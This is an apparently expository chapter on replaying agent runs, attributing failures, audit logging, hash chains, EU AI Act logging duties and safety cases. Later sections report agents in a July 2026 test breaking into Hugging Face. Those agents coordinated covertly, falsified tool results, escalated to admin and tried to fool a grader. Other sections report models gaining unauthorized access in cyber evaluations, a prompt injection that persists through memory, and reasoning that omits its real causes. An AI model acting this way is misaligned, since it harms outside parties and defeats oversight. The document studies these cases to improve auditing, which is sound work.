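Protocols don't always require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents. ACP's ordinary web interface requires a key for requests that change a checkout, but its version for MCP, a standard way to connect models to tools, makes the key optional. In a mathematical model of the protocol, repeating a keyless request to complete a checkout could duplicate both the payment and the order.

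The proposed correction makes the key mandatory and ties it to the caller, the checkout session and the content of the request. After a fork, an agent that chooses again might request $450 under the key for the $400 payment. Because the key is tied to the content, the service can reject that request instead of returning a confirmation for the wrong amount.

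## When a replay is faithful enough

Like reproducibility, the fidelity of a replay depends on a stated standard for what counts as the same. For example, if the company replays the invoice run from its saved responses, the replay might add the same line to `ledger.csv` except that the date is today's. An accountant who wants to know which account number the agent sent can ignore the date, but it matters to a developer who suspects that the agent confused two billing periods.

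### Standards of sameness

| Standard | The replay matches the original if | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same printed output | Every command prints the same text | A file that a silent command overwrote |
| Same final data | The chosen files or database tables end up the same | Login sessions, running programs, random number generators |
| Same verdict | The grader gives both runs the same result | Any data the grader doesn't check |
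| Same later behaviour | Any further series of actions has the same results in both | Differences earlier in the run that left no trace |

Three of these can be ranked from strictest to loosest. If two systems respond identically to every possible later action, they must hold the same readable data, because one possible action is to print the data. If they hold the same data, they get the same verdict, provided the grader looks only at that data. However, two systems can get the same verdict with different data, and even systems with the same data can respond differently to later actions.

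Printed output doesn't fit into this order. As the `mv` example showed, two runs can print the same text and end with different data. The running times that `pytest` prints can also differ when the files are identical.

In the notation used earlier, two states s and s′ meet the strictest standard, written s ~ s′, if for every action a and every outside event w

O(s) = O(s′) and T(s, a, w) ~ T(s′, a, w).

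Computer scientists call two states *bisimilar* if they look the same now and would still look the same after any sequence of actions applied to both. Nobody can check this directly on a real machine, because the possible sequences are endless. In practice, people check one or more weaker standards and assume that the rest of the state won't matter.

One test for coding agents has two criteria. Replaying the agent's edits from the commit where it started must reproduce the committed files exactly, and re-running its shell commands in the same directory must reproduce their output byte for byte. Meeting the first criterion shows that the recorded edits are enough to account for the commit, which is useful if someone later asks whether the agent or a person wrote the code. The second is so strict that a `pytest` command will usually fail it. A failure shows that something outside the record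 affected the output, but not whether it was a missing package or just the clock. A run can also pass both criteria after changing a remote database, because neither criterion covers the database.

Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues argued in *Debug Determinism* (2011) that a replay is useful for debugging an ordinary program if it reproduces the same failure with the same root cause. In their example, a faulty program adds 2 and 2 and prints 5. A replay tool that guarantees only the same output may reconstruct a run in which the inputs were 1 and 4, so 5 is correct and the fault disappears. In another example, a server loses messages because two processes interfere with each other, but the replay loses them because of network congestion. The developer may then conclude that there is nothing to fix.

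A replay of an agent's run can mislead in the same way. An agent might pay the wrong account in the original run because the invoice file was out of date, then pay the wrong account in a second run because the model misread a digit. The second run reproduces the failure but not its cause. The weakness of this standard is that a developer has to know the root cause to be sure that the replay reproduces it. Zamfir and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recording the most detail about the parts of a program where faults are likely.

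### Seventy-one failed runs

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of standard matters. They used AppWorld, a test environment with simulated phone, email, music and payment apps, where an agent acts by writing Python code. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 made with a version of GPT-4o. For the replays, the software started a fresh copy of AppWorld and reran the archived code unchanged, without using a model.

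Each run was replayed twice under each of two settings, for a total of 284 attempts. One setting followed the archive's declared configuration, which gives the random number generator a starting seed. The other also reset the generator to that seed before every step. The strict check required the same printed output at every step, byte-identical records of database changes, and the same verdict with the same number of passed and failed tests.

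| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, data and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 | 26 |
| Data and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 4 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 0 |

One run was too slow to finish under either setting, so its final data remain unknown.

Most of the 26-case gap comes from logins. When an agent logs in to an app, AppWorld uses a random number to set when the login token expires. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed the strict check under the declared settings, the printed output first differed in an expiry time. All 41 runs with at most one login passed under both settings. Of the 30 runs with more than one login, 1 passed under the declared settings and 27 passed when the random number generator was reset.

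At least 24 of those 25 rejections are false alarms if the goal is to check whether the agent's code left the same data behind. They are harder to dismiss when restarting the agent halfway through, because a live agent reads the printed text and may react to it.

In the other four runs, the output and the verdict matched but the data didn't. Liu and Lu opened the databases and found that the changes themselves differed, not just the order in which the software wrote them. The phone app's tables held different rows, and the stored password-reset codes differed. The verdict was still correct because the grader checks only what the task required.

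The number of matches also depends on when the data are exported, because running the grader in this version of AppWorld can change which database the export function reads. Exporting after grading would have reduced the strict matches from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with resets, although the agent's data were intact. Exporting from the original databases corrected all ten affected cases in the group with resets.

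A mismatch can also come from errors in the record itself. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records from TAU-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. To compute a score, the grader runs the correct actions through the same software that logs the agent's actions, so 68 percent of the records contain actions the agent never took. In 58 of these records, the agent made no tool calls, but the log contains the complete correct sequence. Among the records suitable for the test, replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded score 70 percent of the time. Removing the grader's actions raised this to 92 percent.

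### A password reset after a matching replay

One of the AppWorld runs passed the strict check under both settings, and its database tables matched row for row. Liu and Lu then added the same command to each replay, asking the simulated Spotify app to send a password-reset code to a fixed email address. Both calls succeeded and printed the same response, but afterwards the rows for the Spotify user and in the email app differed between the two replays.

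The reset code is random, and the two random number generators had reached different positions. When Liu and Lu gave both generators the same seed just before the call, the difference disappeared. They ran the whole test twice and got the same result each time.

Either code would have worked, so this difference would rarely matter. But it shows that two runs with the same output, data and verdict can still behave differently later, even when the next command is identical.

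In a second test on the same run, the replay settings changed whether a command worked. The run's 20 logins produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but they all produced the same token when the generator was reset before every step. The added commands logged out of the current session and then used the first token to create a playlist. This worked under the declared settings. With resets, logging out had cancelled the only token, so AppWorld rejected the request. When Liu and Lu made both replays log out of the first token, AppWorld rejected the request in both.

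The archived log also contains only one token, which suggests that the replay with resets was closer to the original here. But nobody knows how the original harness handled the generator, and Liu and Lu don't recommend resetting it before every step as a general rule. They note that a tool that compares the content of each request, like the one in *Repair or Resample?*, might have rejected the replay with 20 tokens, though they didn't test this.

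The study is a preprint about one old version of AppWorld, one harness and one model. The 71 runs come from 32 groups of related tasks, and both tests with added commands used a single run chosen because it was informative. In 12 hand-picked cases from another test environment, Liu and Lu found no discrepancies. The counts therefore don't show how often a replay will mislead elsewhere. One counterexample, the password-reset case, is still enough to refute the assumption that matching checks are sufficient.

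### Replay as a test of causes

A developer can use a replay to investigate why a run failed by correcting a suspicious step, running the agent again and seeing whether it succeeds. A success doesn't prove that the step caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction.

A restarted run might fail for a new reason. *Repair or Resample?* restarted 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems from the beginning. The restarts reproduced the original failure only 68 percent of the time, yet none of the three methods that restarted whole runs repaired more than 6.9 percent of the failures within three attempts, so most of the restarts that avoided the original failure must have failed in some other way. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point, then running live, raised the reproduction rate to 81 percent.

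Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control that works like a placebo in a drug trial:

1. The software restores the environment to its state just before step t by repeating the recorded actions. It checks that every observation comes out the same, byte for byte.
2. It carries out a corrected action a′ in place of the agent's own action a_t.
3. The same agent continues alone, five times over.
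4. The software restores the state again, carries out the original action a_t, and lets the agent continue another five times.

The score, which they call causal repair, is

(share of successes after a′) − (share of successes after a_t).

They tested 13 models as diagnosticians on 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online shop. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action. In one run of 44 steps, the agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries and then sent an incomplete email. The models proposed different corrections:

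| Proposed by | Step | Replacement action | Successes after correction | Successes after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 models | 43 | Send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 2 models | 43 | Send a better email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
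| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last proposal looks harmful compared with the placebo, since the agent often recovered from that point if left alone. Without the placebo, it would have looked merely useless. But five continuations is a small sample, and any single row could change a good deal on a second try.

The placebo has to restart the agent at the same step as the correction, because the agent's chance of recovery depends on where it restarts. In these 62 runs, the agent recovered 3.5 percent of the time on average when restarted at its first irreversible action, but 27.7 percent when restarted at a random step. A diagnostician that picked steps at random and changed nothing would appear to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

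Across all 62 failures, causal repair ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. There were five failures that no model could repair.

A repair can work at a step other than the one where the error began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 can repair the run. A shop that wants correct refunds can use either repair, but a developer who wants to know why the agent skipped the policy learns little from the second, even if it scores higher.

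Replay does expose the weakness of always blaming the last step. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that this strategy was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on earlier tests, which compared answers with human or model labels. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change only the last step, its causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

All these results come from one simulated environment, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. The software could also restore the environment exactly, which is impossible after a run has sent a real payment.

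### Failures with more than one cause

Shah's method, *Causal Agent Replay*, runs many continuations from each step. A developer can let the same model choose the action again, force a particular action, replace an observation, edit the history, or switch to another model.

Testing one step at a time overstates the steps' combined effect when a failure requires two mistakes together. Suppose an agent issues an improper refund only if it both misreads the policy and skips the approval check, and each mistake recurs 30 percent of the time when the model chooses again. If the model makes only one of the two choices again, the failure rate drops from 100 to 30 percent, whichever choice it is. The two separate effects add up to 140 percentage points, but making both choices again lowers the failure rate by only 91 points, to 9 percent.

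Shah divides the credit with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. It fixes the recorded actions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the failure rate. In the example, the failure rate is 0.09 with neither action fixed, 0.30 with either one fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Each action therefore adds 0.21 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, an average of 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, the full rise from 0.09 to 1.

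In an artificial run with this structure, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third one. This is a good check of the arithmetic but weak evidence about real agents, because Shah validated the method only on artificial runs of this kind, where the causes were known in advance. Real runs may have sixty steps, and the number of combinations of steps grows so fast that the program has to sample them rather than test them all.

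### Editing the history or restoring the state

Suppose an agent records a $400 invoice in the ledger as $4,000 at step 4, and its monthly report at step 12 overstates the company's spending. A developer wants to know whether the mistake at step 4 caused the wrong report. The developer could restart the agent at step 5 with its history edited to show that it wrote $400, but leave the $4,000 entry in the ledger.

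Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that this test measures only the effect of what the agent sees after the damage has already happened. The ledger still contains $4,000. If the agent reads the ledger before it writes the report, it finds a number that contradicts its own history, which would not happen in the original run or in a run without the mistake. To find the full effect of the mistake, the developer has to correct both the history and the ledger, or restart before step 4.

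| History | Ledger | Question |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $4,000 | How often does the agent produce a wrong report from here? |
| $400 | $4,000 | Does the record of its own mistake change what the agent does? |
| $400 | $400 | What difference did the mistake make overall? |

The experiment in the middle row is useful for testing whether agents do worse after reading their own errors, which requires holding the ledger fixed. But its result isn't evidence about what would have happened without the error.

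Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want researchers to report how closely a restored state matched the original run before they draw conclusions about causes. Comparing restored copies with one another isn't enough. In their snapshot tests described earlier, five copies of each snapshot matched one another in all 24 states because all five started from the same wrong position in the random sequence. In a separate test on AppWorld, copying the saved database files back had no effect because the software kept using a version in memory. The software reported no error, and only a comparison with the saved state revealed the problem.

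How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the claim. Claims about what one particular run would have done require an exact match, including the random numbers. If the claim is about how often the agent fails, the replay only has to produce the same distribution of results, so repeated runs compared with an unedited control can be enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticize *Causal Agent Replay* for reporting neither a measured rate of matching actions nor a comparison between restored and live runs.

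### What another model would have done

Some companies save money by sending the easy steps of a task to a small model and the hard ones to a large model. Testing such a system live is expensive, so testers may use old logs instead. This means assuming that if the large model solved a bug in its own logged run, it would also have solved it after taking over from the small model halfway through.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption on bugs from SWE-bench Verified, using two versions of the open model Qwen3 with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. The software stopped each run at 30 or 70 percent of its length, rebuilt the environment in a new container by repeating the recorded commands, and gave the other model the full history to continue from. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point.

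The table gives the average share of the original run's remaining actions that the new continuation repeated before its first different command. After that point, the log no longer describes the new run.

| Who takes over | Switch at | After a switch | Same model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model from small | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Large model from small | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Small model from large | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
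| Small model from large | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

The first command was different after about three-quarters of the early switches. The controls also diverged, despite a temperature of 0, because the servers' output varied, especially for the small model. The measure is strict because it counts any difference in the text of a command, even between `ls` and `ls -a`, which leave the files in the same state. But those two commands print different text, which becomes part of the history.

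Predictions from the logs also failed to identify which switches would succeed. They matched the live result in 97 to 100 percent of cases, but only because almost every run failed. Three switches solved the bug after a predicted failure, and two failed after a predicted success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the models solved at most 3 percent of the bugs on their own, so stronger models might be easier to predict.

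Gonuguntla checked the rebuilt environments by comparing return codes, which indicate whether a command succeeded. The codes matched for 99.99 percent of 11,702 repeated commands. This is a weak check, because `mv` returns the same success code whether or not it overwrites a file. The control runs partly compensate, because any error in rebuilding the environment would affect them too.

A company can use logs to reliably predict the effect of a rule that stops a run as soon as some condition occurs, because the log already contains everything up to that moment. *agent-risk* (2026) found that logs predicted the effect of such a rule well as long as the agent didn't know about it. When the prompt announced the rule, more runs ended early than predicted, because the logs came from agents that had never read the announcement.

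## What an audit record can establish

After an incident, a company may be unable to run its agent again, or may have no reason to. It still has to work out what happened from the records it kept. Suppose an agent is clearing up a test system when the company's online shop goes down. The agent's log contains this entry:

`kubectl delete deployment web` (exit code 0)

The exit code indicates that the command succeeded. But the command's target depends on the settings in effect when it runs, and the entry doesn't identify the cluster. The agent may have taken down the shop, or it may have deleted a harmless test program shortly before something else took down the shop.

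### Five audit questions

Investigators may ask five questions about an action, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | What a list of commands leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent issue? | The exact command or request, its time, and the run it came from | Further commands issued by a script that the agent started |
| What did it change? | The affected objects before and after | Which objects the command reached, and what happened to them |
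| What had the agent been shown? | The model's exact input before the action | Almost all of that input |
| Why did it act? | That input, any reasoning written before the action, and repeated runs with parts of the input changed | The reasoning and the comparison runs |
| Who is answerable? | The account, the approval, the permissions, and the people who set them | The people, and usually the account |

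Knowing why an agent acted doesn't establish who is responsible. If a model confuses two clusters, the company may still be at fault for giving a test agent access to the live cluster. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also separates finding the technical cause of a failure from assigning legal or organizational responsibility for it.

### The same entry with more detail

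A fuller entry for the same command might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Command and exit code | `kubectl delete deployment web`, 0 |
| Resolved target | `web` on the cluster `shop-live`, object ID 7c1e |
| Credentials | Account `deploy-bot`, which has access to the test and live clusters |
| State version | 48190 when the agent last read it, 48213 when the command ran |
| Resulting change | Deployment removed at 14:02:07, last of six running copies stopped at 14:02:41 |

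The target shows that the agent deleted the live shop. The times let the company check whether the outage began when the copies stopped. By default, Kubernetes stops them in the background after removing the deployment, so a harness that writes its entry as soon as the command returns may not record the copies stopping. The version numbers show that something changed the deployment after the agent read it, so a time-of-check to time-of-use fault is possible. The credentials explain why the cluster accepted the request. But if several people and agents use `deploy-bot`, the account name doesn't identify which of them sent it.

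The entry still doesn't establish whether the agent had been shown the name `shop-live`, which matters because going ahead after seeing the name is a different fault from never having seen it. The command that displays a deployment's status doesn't print the cluster's name. An earlier command may have printed it, but the harness may have cut that line before the model received it.

When several agents share an environment, the log also needs to include the order in which their actions took effect. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied *settlement*, how an environment decides which conflicting actions succeed. They had six simulated agents each propose one move on a grid, then processed the proposals in all 720 orders. When the software carried out the moves one at a time, the same proposals led to four sets of final positions in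 one arrangement and six in another. When it collected all the proposals before deciding, the order made no difference, provided the agents' priorities stayed fixed.

An auditor with only the proposals therefore couldn't work out where the agents ended up. This may rarely matter. Chen and colleagues found no case in which two agents had a valid claim to the same place among the 5,379 proposals in the usable parts of 30 archived runs with language models.

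### Four places to keep a log

| Kept by | Can record | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own notes, plans and explanations | Whatever the model omitted or got wrong |
| The harness | The model's input and output, tool calls, approvals | What a command did without printing anything |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, user accounts | The user's request, the model's input, other computers |
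| The outside service | Requests, credentials, changes to its own data | Which agent sent a request, if several share an account |

The agent's own notes are the weakest evidence, because the agent can usually edit them. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record to a store that the agent cannot modify, since a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong.

A harness may record only the command that starts a script, while the script runs hundreds more. The operating system can record activity that the harness doesn't. Linux, for example, can log each program that starts, along with the user account and the process that started it. But an agent that gains administrator rights on the machine may be able to turn this logging off.

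The outside service usually has the best evidence of a payment or a deleted volume, and the agent normally can't edit that evidence. The company then has to match the service's record to its own. This is easy if the harness attaches a unique identifier to each request and the service stores it. Otherwise the company has to match the records by times, addresses and credentials.

### Hash chains

A *hash chain* makes it harder to alter a log without detection. Let r_i be the i-th record and H a hash function. The harness stores each record with the code

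h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i).

Each code depends on the one before it, so changing record 2 changes h_2 and every later code. If someone edits only that record, it no longer matches the stored h_2. If they also recalculate h_2 and the later codes, an auditor can still detect the change by comparing the final code with a copy of the original kept elsewhere.

If the forger can also replace the separately kept final value, the falsified log passes. Chen and colleagues tested their checker on logs of 12 scripted runs. When it had the original final value, it rejected all 1,332 damaged logs, which contained deleted, duplicated, swapped, altered or missing records. Without that value, it accepted all 144 logs that had lost their last records, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. In 12 further cases, they changed a record and recalculated the codes, and all 12 logs passed the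 internal checks and failed only when compared with the original values.

Chen and colleagues used their logs to rebuild the simulated world correctly at all 156 checkpoints without calling a model. They conclude that "Replay verifies consistency, not authenticity," meaning that a perfectly consistent log can still be false.

Shah and Kathrotia's design also uses hash chains, and its threat model explicitly excludes an operator who can rewrite the store. A company that wants outsiders to trust its log can regularly send the latest hash to an independent party. The company then can't secretly change the records that hash covers, although the records may have been false when it wrote them.

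### Recording how information reached the model

A harness moves information among the model's current input, the history of the run, the environment, and any memory that lasts between runs. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording, for each such transfer, what went in, what came out, where the information came from, how far to trust it, and which approval was in force.

In one example, an agent reads a long web page that contains a planted instruction. To make room, the harness shortens the history and drops a restriction set by the user. Some of the page's content goes into the agent's long-term memory. In a later session, the harness retrieves that content and the agent takes a forbidden action.

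A tool log may contain the page visit and the forbidden action but nothing that connects them. With transfer records, an auditor can trace the action's input back through the memory entry to the page and see where the restriction disappeared. This loss seems common. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which methods for shortening the history kept an average of only 17 percent of users' restrictions.

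Even the exact text sent to a model can be an incomplete record of what influenced it. One study examined agents whose harness had undone some earlier steps. The server still held its calculations for the deleted text, and in 25 of 63 cases these changed a later decision, even though the new request no longer contained that text. Clearing the old calculations fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in servers that keep a session open after the harness has undone part of it.

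They tested their records on 240 artificial runs, of which 120 had no fault and 20 had each of six kinds of fault. The table gives the share of faulty runs in which each kind of record identified the exact step where the fault began.

| Record | Correct step found |
|---|---|
| Standard tracing of agent events | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
| Without the links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |
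| Without approvals and snapshot identifiers | 65.0% |
| Without a record of what each rewrite dropped | 83.3% |

The tool log's 16.7 percent is 20 of 120 runs. Each of the six kinds of fault also had 20 runs, so the log may have caught one kind and missed the other five. The comparison favours the transfer records, because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the records' fields to reveal them. The result is good evidence that a tool log lacks necessary information, but not that fuller records would find the cause of 98 percent of real failures. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that they still need to test the system on live agents.

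### An agent's account of its own reasons

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had guessed and hadn't checked. This text is a new output of the model. If the agent deleted the volume at step t and explained itself at a later step n, then

action = π(h_t, z_t) and explanation = π(h_n, z_n).

The later history h_n includes the deletion, its consequences and a request to explain them. The model can read the earlier text if the harness still supplies it, but it has no record of the computation that chose the command. Its explanation is therefore an inference from the transcript, much like one a human reader could make. An auditor can look for a check in the transcript to test the claim that the agent hadn't checked, but the claim that it had guessed is harder to test.

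Reasoning that the model wrote before the action is better evidence, because it was part of the history when the model chose the command. It can still omit what influenced the choice. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

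Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports a similar test in which the questions contained hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models may give different rates, but the results are still a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a complete list of causes. To test whether a stated reason mattered, an investigator has to remove it from the history and run the agent repeatedly from that step.

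### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 took part in the attack.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning.

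OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues checked 15 messages about the attack against this set and found the writers of only three. OpenAI later supplied a larger set, compiled by searching for runs that had used the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact command behind 93 and the likely source of six more. An investigation based on the first set alone would have missed most of the activity, even though each transcript might have looked complete.

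The transcripts did not record when each action happened. The investigators found places where a command's output happened to include the current time, and estimated the times in between from the number of intervening steps. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and estimates were less reliable where a transcript contained few clock readings.

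Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own timelines for some technical details of the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account during its investigation. These matches are convincing because the two companies had kept their records separately.

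Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which agents had falsified tool results by altering the software that ran their commands. In one, a command that should have printed REAL and then paused appears to have returned SPOOFTEST at once. A hash chain would have preserved this false result. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

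Other activity was missing from the record. When a container reset, the agent's recent history disappeared from the transcript and from the model's input, but its messages to other agents remained. One agent later came across messages it had sent and wrote that it didn't remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3 to 4 percent of what the agents did after finding the message board. Allowing for other gaps as well, they believe they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

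Wijk and colleagues also couldn't be certain that the messages were intact, because agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages. They found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the software store, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then.

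The agents' written reasoning was often frank about why they acted as they did. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and they wanted to find out how to fool it, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. Without the written reasoning, investigators would have struggled to explain why agents that had already worked out the correct answers kept looking for ways to disguise how they had got them.

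But nobody could test these explanations on the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so the investigators couldn't restart an agent with a particular message removed and see whether it still joined the attack.

There was so much material that Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes missed at first. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description. The analysis agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

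The agents shared credentials for the software store, so the account name alone couldn't show which agent had acted. The people responsible for the test are easier to identify, but agent transcripts don't record their decisions. OpenAI says that a security alert on 27 June led its staff to agents using the store as a message board, and that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

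The outside investigators didn't assess that response or the safeguards, because OpenAI's terms excluded both. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report gives a formal start date of 26 June, but almost all of the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's account of the response and the safeguards.

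### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that manages a company's servers isn't high-risk merely because it can delete them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that are under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise.

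The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

Neither article expressly requires a record of system state. Article 12 comes closest by requiring systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data to log the database against which they checked each input. For other systems, a provider could argue that logging commands and exit codes is enough. A regulator could reply that the Act requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that a deletion isn't traceable if the log doesn't identify what was deleted. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but the text doesn't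 settle the question.

### Privacy, secrets and storage

Most of the extra fields take up little space. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte. The records contain hashes and pointers, and the full text they point to needs more space. Screenshots need the most space, at hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes per thousand transfers. The company can't retake them later, because the screen will have changed.

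Privacy is harder to deal with because the model's exact input may contain customers' messages, medical details or personnel files. Replacing an email address with an ordinary hash gives little protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using hashes that also depend on a secret key, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. If the company later deletes the text, the hash can still confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from the hash.

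Full logs can also collect passwords and access keys, because commands often print them. Leftover keys were dangerous in the July incident. OpenAI reports that agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the software store, and used it to regain administrator access. But preserved credentials also helped the two companies discover that they were investigating the same attack. A harness can keep this benefit with less risk by logging a keyed hash of each credential instead of the credential itself.

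A company can also limit detailed records to the points where it accepts an agent's work. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes keeping the approved starting state, the path the run took, the result of a predefined check, and the state accepted afterwards. This suits a code change that has no effect until somebody approves it. It suits the deleted shop less well, because the damage happened before any such check.

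For actions that take effect immediately, approvals and accurate times are good first things to record. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through a rule-based monitor. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained times, so the monitor couldn't tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones and raised false alarms on 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

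## What a safety test shows about states it did not include

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent has to predict how the agent will behave in states that nobody has recorded. The company may set out its reasons in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries in which failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power.

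Suppose the company wants its agent to pay suppliers' invoices, one per run. It runs the agent 300 times on a test copy of its accounts, and the agent never pays the wrong supplier. The usual argument for deployment is then:

1. The agent behaved acceptably in the tested states.
2. The tested states represent the states of deployment.
3. Therefore, the agent will behave acceptably in deployment.

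*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides a case of this kind into claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and concludes that agents mainly weaken the argument. The claim may be clear and the test results accurate, but the results no longer give enough reason to believe the claim.

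### Whether the agent passed

Even the first premise can be false without anyone noticing, because a grader usually checks only part of what an agent did. In the invoice test, the grader might check the account number on each payment but miss that the agent emailed a supplier's bank details to a stranger.

Testers can review whole trajectories, but they have to do it promptly. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the earliest evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months before the review.

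### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose the first premise is true, the runs are independent, and each has the same probability p of failure. The probability that none of the 300 runs fails is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1 percent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the test would have produced at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time. The agent may never fail, but the test cannot rule out 10,000 failures in a million runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the bound from 300 runs doubles to 2 percent.

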